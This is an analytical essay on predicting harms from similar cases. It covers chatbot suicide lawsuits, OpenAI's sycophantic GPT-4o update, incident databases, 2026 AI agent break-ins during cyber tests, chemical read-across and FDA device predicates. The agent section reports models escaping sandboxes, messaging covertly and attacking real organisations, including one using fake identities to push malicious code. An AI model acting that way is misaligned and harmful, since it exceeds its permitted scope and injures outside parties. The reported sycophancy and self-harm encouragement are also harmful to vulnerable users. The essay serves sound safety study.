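Character.AI lets people talk to characters based on real or fictional people. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, seven months earlier. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that the company had no proper safeguards against the relationship he formed with its chatbots, and that the platform didn't respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, he was messaging a chatbot in the moments before his death,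 and it encouraged him to "come home".

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms weren't public at the time. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the court approved rules for selling its assets on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In the United States, such a filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason Character.AI filed, since *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports significant revenue problems.

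OpenAI faces similar claims. Adam Raine's parents sued it in 2025 after his death, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, including the one he used. OpenAI said that it takes safety seriously, and it introduced parental controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). In a November 2025 court filing, it denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI that month, according to news reports listed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). The cases against OpenAI were still open in January 2026, when the Character.AI cases were nearly over.

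These cases provide limited evidence about whether chatbots caused the harm. Conversation logs can show what a chatbot wrote, and engineers can run the same model again to see whether it repeats a dangerous answer. But they can't rerun the months of conversation that came before, or find out whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot. The Character.AI cases were also settled, so no trial would test the evidence on cause.

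*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that observational studies can't show whether AI companions make people lonelier or lonely people seek them out, and that long-term evidence on adolescents is limited.

### The flattering update and the people in distress

The cause is clearer for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the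 update anyway.

Weidinger and colleagues' comparison with recommender systems fits this case well because they had tied the risk to what developers optimise for, and users' approval is close to the kind of measure they had in mind. As Li and colleagues note, Sharma and colleagues had also published direct evidence by then that training on people's preferences can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. So OpenAI could have tested for the problem without any analogy to social media.

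The episode shows that the update changed ChatGPT's behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people the update harmed. Six months later, OpenAI published figures on users in distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
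|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The figures cover people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without the chatbot.

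### What the forecasters got right and wrong

The forecasters were right about the kind of harm. By the end of 2021, researchers had described people trusting human-like chatbots too much, confiding in them and using them for therapy. But nobody could tell from the reference systems how common this would be, because ELIZA had few users and the studies of Replika relied on interviews and forum posts.

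Early warnings about chatbots were only partly right about who would be at risk. Xie and Pentina pointed to socially vulnerable people, and the Italian regulator named children a year before Setzer died. Weidinger and colleagues didn't single out children or mention suicide in their passages on trust in human-like chatbots.

How the harm would happen was harder to predict. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, found little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more likely to adopt its beliefs. In one study it cites, seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted whether people changed their beliefs better than seeing it as conscious did, though the task was a general knowledge quiz.

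ChatGPT also shows the danger of comparing products by the wrong features. OpenAI offered it as a general assistant, so an analyst who compared products by their advertised purpose would have matched Replika with Character.AI and left ChatGPT out, although some people confided in ChatGPT much as others did in those two products.

The companies seem to have done little in response to the warnings. Weidinger and colleagues labelled the risks of misplaced trust "anticipated", which in their scheme called for more analysis, and recommended a "mitigation strategy" only for observed risks such as harmful stereotypes. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s about a year after Garcia sued, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. The Italian regulator acted early, but its order covered one company in one country. Other developers may have heeded the warnings and avoided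 harm, which would leave no incident to record.

### Harms that build up slowly

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They drew the incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and assigned each a single main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
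|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or used the system | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Failure of the model itself | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The first group includes 146 incidents in which people relied too much on a system or its design made it seem misleadingly human. If these proportions are roughly right, an analyst who matches products only by their underlying model will miss most of what goes wrong for children. The researchers call the findings on causes provisional because two coders often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

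The most frequently recorded harm was sexualised depiction, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common problem. Parents and journalists can report a definite event, such as a fake nude image circulating around a school, but when a teenager gradually stops seeing friends, there may never be a single event to report.

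Incident databases may also under-record dependence on chatbots. Each incident gets one code for harm to an individual, and Setzer's was "loss of life". His months of attachment appear only in the code for the cause. If he had become just as dependent on the same chatbot but survived, there might have been no entry.

Safety tests that judge replies one at a time have a similar blind spot. Suppose a reviewer reads one chatbot reply to each of 200 users and finds nothing wrong. One user might receive that many replies in a week, but she can't see whether the chatbot keeps telling him that his friends can't be trusted. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) makes the same point about human-like chatbots, whose replies can each be warm and appropriate while the overall pattern damages the user's beliefs and relationships.

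Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook cumulative harms. No dramatic event attracts attention. It is hard to tell whether chatbot use caused someone's isolation or was a response to it. Researchers also have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a time period before they can measure any change. Methods for finding signals in drug reports don't solve this, because they count reports, and people rarely report changes they haven't noticed.

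### Mechanisms to investigate

Li and colleagues argue that social media can still guide research on chatbots if people use it to find "mechanisms to investigate" and don't assume that the harms will be the same. One such mechanism is a feedback loop in which a person's interests affect what they choose to read, which then affects their interests. With a chatbot, earlier replies may likewise influence the person's next question.

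Li and colleagues hypothesize that this loop could be tighter in a chatbot than in a social media feed. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. Users tell a chatbot directly what they fear or want, while a feed has to infer this from clicks. Some chatbots also remember earlier sessions, and the same chatbot may give advice on work, relationships and shopping. If Li and colleagues are right, these differences make chatbots more dangerous than social media, yet each one would lower the harm predicted by a similarity score.

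The cited experiments had mixed results. Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks and found that the type of chatbot or conversation they were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappier people used it more. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. De Freitas and colleagues found that companions briefly reduced loneliness.

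An analyst who assumed that chatbots harm people in the way social media supposedly does would have overlooked the possible benefit. The analogy is more useful as a list of things to test, which would have led to studies like these. Franklin used the resemblance between lightning and electricity in the same way. Ideally, companies would run the tests before millions of teenagers used the product, but a four-week trial won't detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

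### Lists of harms and failures of imagination

Developers often look for harms by working through a list of known ones. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) that such lists can narrow what people look for. They borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for overly simple visions of the future.

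Boyarskaya and colleagues examined 35 papers from a 2020 AI conference that required authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. Some authors considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster. Boyarskaya and colleagues also criticise the usual academic focus on two kinds of harm, unfair distribution of resources and unfair depiction of people. Dependence on an AI companion is neither, so a developer who checked only for those two would have missed it. They recommend starting from the specific system and asking who could be affected, what it lets people do and in what circumstances it could hurt them.

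In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) argue, in effect, that a better list of harms helps. Without one, they argue, a team depends on whatever its members happen to think of. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five broad groups. One group covers damage to relationships and includes "diminished health and well-being", with emotional manipulation among its causes. A developer who worked through the list in 2023 would at least have found a heading that fits AI companions.

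Shelby and colleagues distinguish known harms from emergent ones. Some kinds of system are fairly consistently linked to certain harms. For example, a model trained on ordinary text is likely to reproduce stereotypes unless developers intervene. Shelby and colleagues offer the known harms as a starting point for new kinds of system, on which there may be little research. They accept that their list could also hinder imagination by drawing attention away from harms it omits.

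Neither paper tested its claim. The Farsight experiment comes closest to a test. People listed more harms after using that tool, but not after using written guidance. This suggests a list helps more when it relates to the product someone is building, which fits Boyarskaya and colleagues' advice. But the experiment didn't measure whether the tool distracted people from other harms.

Weidinger and colleagues included misplaced trust in a published list of harms in 2021, so a lack of imagination wasn't the main problem with companions. But a list can mislead by presenting related harms separately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that emotional dependence may magnify the effect of unsafe advice, because people give more weight to a trusted confidant. A developer who rated "dependence" and "unsafe advice" separately might consider each tolerable and never ask what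 happens when a lonely teenager gets bad advice from the chatbot he trusts most.

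## Break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026

Developers log what their AI systems do during tests, so when one company reports a failure, others can search their own logs for similar failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools with little supervision. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

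The tests were meant to measure hacking ability. Typically, an agent has to find information hidden in a simulated computer network. Developers often reduce safeguards for these tests, for example by turning off the *classifiers* that block dangerous activity, because they want to know what the model could do without them.

### The order of events

Several of the tests took place at Irregular, a company that checks new models for AI developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran another.

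| Who ran the test | Models | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal model | From April | 30 July |
| Irregular, for Google | Gemini | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | An internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | From 11 July | 21 July |
| AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | By 4 August |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | OpenAI models | By late July | 4 August |
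| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | By late July | 5 August |

The Hugging Face break-in became public first, although the Anthropic and Google cases had begun earlier. The Google case, one of the earliest, was the last of these to become public.

The problems at OpenAI also began well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, and one got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. The company fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week.

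OpenAI failed to learn from the closest possible reference case, similar behaviour by agents in the same research environment a few weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The account of the earlier weeks therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

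### A search prompted by another company's case

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and publicly disclosed the link the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, starting on 23 July.

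Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic had used similarity to find harm that had happened up to three months earlier.

The search worked partly because Anthropic looked for any run in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in its software, but Claude had used an internet connection that was open by mistake. If Anthropic had searched only for another breakout, it would have missed all three incidents.

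Meta's and Google's public statements give no sign of a similar search. Meta told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such incidents. Google learned of its case at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular says it informed the affected developers in late July. So Google, and probably Meta, learned of the break-ins from Irregular, their test partner.

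Even so, these discoveries may trace back to OpenAI's disclosure. The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic's search, which seems to have prompted Irregular's. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed all the relevant logs after working with one of its customers on the problem. On 29 July it notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also entered a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had to guess that its tests might have failed as OpenAI's had, whereas Irregular knew it had given the same test to several customers' models.

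The searches may have missed some incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its review was finding a few cases in other tests where models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on public services, which it described as less serious than the Hugging Face break-in.

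### What each disclosure let others infer

After Hugging Face's announcement, other companies knew that an AI agent could carry out such an attack. They learned only on 21 July that a safety test could be the source. This news justified a search but gave them no particular reason to suspect Irregular, because OpenAI had run the test itself.

Anthropic's post on 30 July was more useful for predicting the next case because it named Irregular as the test partner. Anyone who knew Irregular's other customers now had a good reason to ask them about their own tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, sensibly cautioned at the time that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern, though it said the risk was no longer hypothetical.

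Journalists asked whether there had been further cases. Mercer (2026) raised the possibility in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* on 7 August, six weeks before Google confirmed one. Irregular already knew the answer, so outsiders were trying to predict something the company could have told them.

The disclosures by OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August added little independent evidence. Irregular says that all the disclosures involving its tests after 30 July concern the same underlying issue and aren't materially separate incidents. The later cases did show, however, that models from different developers could make the same mistake.

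Google told reporters that it hadn't needed to disclose its case, that Gemini had stopped before doing further damage, and that its safety measures had worked as intended. But until mid-September, an outside analyst comparing developers would have found no harm of this kind on Google's record and might have taken that as evidence of safety.

Irregular's own account could have encouraged that mistake. In the post, published in August, Irregular says it timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google confirmed its case only on 18 September. Unless Irregular revised the text later, a reader in August would have wrongly concluded that every affected developer had come forward. The Record also reports criticism that Irregular disclosed much less than AISI did about its own tests, which makes Irregular's explanation harder to check.

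### Shared conditions or shared models

The cases fall into three groups according to who ran the test.

| | OpenAI's test | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the models that acted | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Reduced, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI | Cyber classifiers off |
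| Obstacles to the task | Many tasks that no OpenAI model had solved | Simulated target out of reach in two of Anthropic's three incidents | Hard task, with faulty instructions in some runs |

Shared ancestry is a poor explanation for the Irregular cases, since the models came from four developers. A flaw in the test is a better explanation. Irregular had invented a company for its agents to attack, without realising that the name matched a real internet domain. In a few runs, agents attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says most frontier models could easily have exploited that site, so the case isn't evidence of anything notable about a particular model. Irregular works for the developers and has a reason to present their models favourably, but it is also blaming its own test.

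Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the company name, so the name doesn't explain all of them. All three involved an open internet connection that Anthropic hadn't known about. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models that there was no internet access, which also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

An open internet connection can't explain the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had blocked direct access. An analyst who recorded only whether the internet was open would have rated OpenAI's test as safe. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes OpenAI's case from the configuration errors in the Meta and Anthropic cases. ComplexDiscovery, which also counts a case involving the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, argues against treating the four events as repeats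 of a single escape, because different controls failed.

According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This removes the most obvious cause of its own cases, but it might not stop agents as persistent as OpenAI's, which also began without internet access.

Also in all three groups, agents often went beyond the test when they were stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved at the time of the break-in. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real systems after failing to reach its simulated target. AISI also suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some of its agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

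Being stuck may therefore be a better warning sign than the state of the internet connection, which differed between the groups. But this sign was identified only in hindsight, like the features that explained emergent misalignment. Agents must also have been stuck in a great many tests without attacking anyone. Researchers would have to compare those tests with the ones that went wrong to learn how much being stuck raises the risk.

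The choice of model may matter more after an agent has reached a real system. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that it was probably dealing with a real company. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't part of a controlled comparison. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

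### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's test allows a more direct comparison between models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a security challenge a total of 122 times, on an existing simulated network and a new one. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour.

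The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks in what it calls a routine evaluation. It was not trying to find out whether the behaviour seen at OpenAI would recur in other models, but the results can serve as a rough test of this because several models faced broadly the same conditions.

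| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour recurred in a model from another developer, but its frequency varied between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to this and runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

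However, the runs weren't independent. Much of the activity came from one agent that kept going for a long time. Agents also left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one agent's misbehaviour could make another's more likely. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved a credential that another developer's agent had left online. The faulty instructions affected only some runs, and if those runs were spread unevenly between models, that could also have widened the gap.

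Still, test conditions alone are unlikely to explain the violations, since five models made 44 attempts under similar conditions without a recorded violation. The results also count against Anthropic's tentative suggestion that newer models behave better, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and took 17 of the 19 actions.

Anthropic's search for unexpected internet access would have missed the runs in AISI's test, because AISI had allowed access on purpose. AISI is now auditing its earlier tests for comparable behaviour, so its reviewers will have to look at what agents did online.

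### Rare events and missing comparisons

If Irregular's cases count as one, the table of test conditions describes only three separate set-ups. The rates within them also vary enormously.

Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, with break-ins usually coming after hundreds of steps. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12, but that figure includes failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Even so, the wide gap suggests that "internet on, safeguards reduced" is too vague a description for predicting how often an agent will misbehave.

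Developers are also hard to compare because these incidents are rare. A developer that runs only a few thousand simulations may see none, just as a small drug trial can miss a rare side effect. Developers missing from the list may have been lucky, run fewer tests, failed to check their logs, or left incidents unreported.

The companies reported only what happened under the conditions they used, so their cases can't show which condition mattered most. Researchers could find out by giving the same models the same tasks inside a sealed imitation of the internet and changing one condition at a time. They could vary the safeguards, make some tasks impossible, and tell only some agents which systems were off limits.

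The last of these would test Anthropic's view that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had clearly said which systems were in and out of scope. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt this. Its instructions identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems they couldn't, according to OpenAI, yet some agents still went after outside targets. But AISI hadn't told them what they could and couldn't do on the internet, so clearer instructions might still have helped.

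### From tests to products

These cases are weaker evidence about released models, because those models normally have more safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Under Bartha's test, the analogy fails if this difference between the two settings is critical.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was struck that developers with so much experience of testing agents hadn't anticipated the incidents better. In an interview for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), she asked what chance other organisations would have of containing such models if the models' own developers couldn't.

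The cryptographer Matthew Green has made a more specific prediction, which Willison quoted on 1 October. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they passed messages through a shared software store. Green imagines people's personal AI agents passing messages through email, Slack or shared documents instead. He thinks this has all the ingredients for a *worm*, a harmful program that spreads from one computer to another. His comparison depends on how the agents are connected, so it could apply even to products built on a different model. Developers could test the prediction by connecting personal agents in a sealed network, with their normal safeguards on, and checking whether a harmful instruction given to one of them reaches the others.

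## Rules that accept similarity as evidence of safety

Similarity can also count in a new product's favour. Chemical companies in Europe can skip some animal tests if a substance closely resembles one with known effects, and makers of medical devices in the United States can often avoid clinical trials on the same grounds. Since 2025 a European code of practice has allowed something similar for the most capable AI models. A regulator who wrongly accepts a resemblance can let people use a dangerous product that nobody has properly tested, which is worse than the unnecessary test that results when an analyst wrongly suspects a harm.

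### Read-across for chemicals

Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, companies must supply safety data on the substances they sell. If a company has no result for skin irritation, for example, it may be able to use the result for a similar substance, a method called read-across, which GenRA automates. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* reports that read-across was the main way companies avoided new animal tests in the data they submitted after the first REACH deadlines, in 2010 and 2013.

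The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) evaluates these submissions. Under its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)*, structural similarity is necessary for a prediction but not enough to justify it. The company must also explain why the shared structure should produce the same effect and why the remaining differences don't matter. ECHA requires this explanation because, according to one of its presentations, very similar substances can have very different effects, as drugs that form activity cliffs do.

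Suppose the body quickly breaks two substances down into the same acid, which causes the toxic effect. A company could argue for read-across by measuring how fast each substance breaks down and showing that their other breakdown products, which differ, are harmless. High structural similarity, as measured by the Tanimoto coefficient, would establish neither point. The requirement to show both is close to Bartha's two conditions for a good analogy, a clear connection in the source and no critical difference in the target.

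Under the framework, chemists compare substances by their main constituents, but ECHA warns that an impurity may determine how toxic a substance is. Two products with the same main constituent would have identical fingerprints even if only one contained the harmful impurity.

ECHA's assessors grade each part of the argument from 1 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable with high confidence). A 3 means confidence is just sufficient, and a 2 means the argument is unacceptable in its current form. If ECHA finds the explanation implausible or the documentation insufficient, it can reject the prediction and ask for new data, usually from animal tests. According to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, some researchers now support their explanations with measurements of how chemicals affect gene activity and metabolism. These measurements help show whether two similar molecules behave alike in the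 body.

### Software compared with repeated animal tests

Skipping an animal test is less of a loss if the test is unreliable. In *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)* (2018), Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues found, for each kind of standard test, at least 350 chemicals on which laboratories had run that test more than once. According to HealthDay's *Machine learning can improve chemical toxicity prediction* (2018), a repeat had a 78% to 96% chance of producing the same result, depending on the test, but its sensitivity for toxic chemicals was only 50% to 87%.

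Luechtefeld and colleagues then trained software on more than 866,000 records of chemical properties and hazards. They report a *balanced accuracy* of 80% to 95% across nine health hazards. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals and the share of harmless chemicals that the software identifies correctly. For the six most used tests, *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* gives the figures in the first two rows below, and the third row follows from them.

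| | Repeated animal test | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 87% |
| Toxic chemicals identified | 69% | 89% |
| Harmless chemicals identified | 93% | 85% |

The software finds more of the toxic chemicals than a repeated animal test does, but it raises more false alarms. For a rule that lets companies skip tests, false alarms are a better kind of error than missed toxic chemicals. If 100 of 1,000 chemicals were toxic, the software would pass 776 as harmless, including 11 toxic ones. A repeated animal test would pass 868, including 31 toxic ones.

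Software trained on animal tests could match their results better than another animal test does. One explanation is that the software draws on many related chemicals, so random errors in the individual tests partly cancel out. This doesn't remove errors that all the tests share. If rats tolerate a chemical that harms people, software trained on rat tests will wrongly predict that the chemical is safe for people.

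Alves, Borba and colleagues (2018) challenged the claim in a letter to the journal, *Oy Vey! A Comment on "Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data"*. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung (2018) replied in *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* that their critics had judged the method as if it were a traditional model for predicting toxicity from structure. Mike Rasenberg, head of computational assessment at ECHA, called the original paper "a good initiative" but said that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer", according to Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests*.

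The comparison may be unfair for at least two reasons. The animal figures come from several hundred chemicals per test, while the software's come from thousands. Laboratories may be more likely to repeat an animal test when the first result is unclear, which would make animal tests look less consistent than they usually are. The software's score also comes from cross-validation, which tests the software on results hidden from it and favours chemicals with close relatives in the database. A company with a truly novel substance may have no close relative to compare it with.

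### Medical devices and their predicates

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which the FDA takes to mean that it is as safe and effective, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*. The FDA calls the earlier device the *predicate*, and it serves the same purpose as a reference system in this field.

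The strength of this evidence depends on how much is known about the predicate. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researcher Ordóñez explains that clearance shows a device is equivalent to one on the market, not that it helps patients.

For some devices, the public can see very little of the evidence for safety. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of surgical mesh, a netting implanted to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them were on sale before the present system began in 1976, and the FDA's website has no information on their safety. One of these two, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Another six lacked the public summary that the law requires. The summaries of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and contained no clinical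 data. The FDA may hold evidence that it hasn't published, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the meshes were dangerous.

### When the predicate is dangerous

A Class I recall is the FDA's most serious kind, for devices that are likely to cause serious harm or death. Manufacturers may still use such a device as a predicate. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, and could identify predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

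The researchers got that figure by working backwards from recalled devices, so it doesn't show how risky a recalled predicate is. They therefore also worked forwards from the 156 devices, 104 of which had served as predicates for 265 later ones. Devices cleared on the basis of predicates with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

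Serious recalls are rare, though. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. If that were the normal rate, a risk 6.4 times as high for devices with a recalled predicate would be about 2%. A recalled predicate would then be a good reason to examine a new device closely, but about 98 in 100 such devices would never have a serious recall.

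In a report by RAPS (2023), a professional society for people who work in regulation, an expert named Henry objected that a manufacturer may recall a device because of unforeseen circumstances or a later change that went wrong, neither of which has to affect the device's successors. The link could also arise because the two devices come from the same manufacturer or do the same risky job, if the matching didn't fully account for these factors.

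Banning recalled predicates might prevent fewer problems than expected. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predicates had already been recalled when the FDA cleared the next device. The rest were recalled later, too late for a ban to help. After each recall, regulators would also have needed to check the device's descendants for the same fault.

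A companion study by Everhart and colleagues, *Association between regulatory submission characteristics*, covered devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, while devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Faults in older predicates have had more time to come to light, which may explain the lower risk. Simpler devices may also tend to have older predicates.

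The alternative to 510(k) is full premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices with full approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. But the FDA requires full approval for the riskiest devices, so recall rates alone can't show which route is safer.

### How small differences add up

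Each device in a chain can be very similar to its predicate while the last has little in common with the first. Suppose the first device has ten features, and each new device replaces one of the original features with a new one. Each device and its predicate then have 11 distinct features between them and share nine, so their Jaccard similarity is always 9/11, or about 0.82.

| Generations after the first device | Similarity to immediate predicate | Similarity to first device |
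|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 |

A regulator who requires a similarity of 0.8 to the predicate would clear all ten successors. If only the first device went through a clinical trial, that trial would have tested a product that has no features in common with the latest one. Risk can also build up. If each successor is 5% riskier than the device before it, which might pass as equivalent, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the first device.

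In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced the chains of predicates for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices originated from devices without AI in the first generation. For some devices in haematology and radiology, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern.

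A hypothetical series of programs shows why a change of task matters. The first program measures a tumour that a radiologist has already found, the second outlines tumours, the third points out suspicious areas, and the fourth decides which scans a radiologist should read first. The radiologist can see a bad measurement and correct it. But if the fourth program puts an urgent scan at the bottom of the pile, nobody may look at it for days, and the evidence for the first program did not cover that risk.

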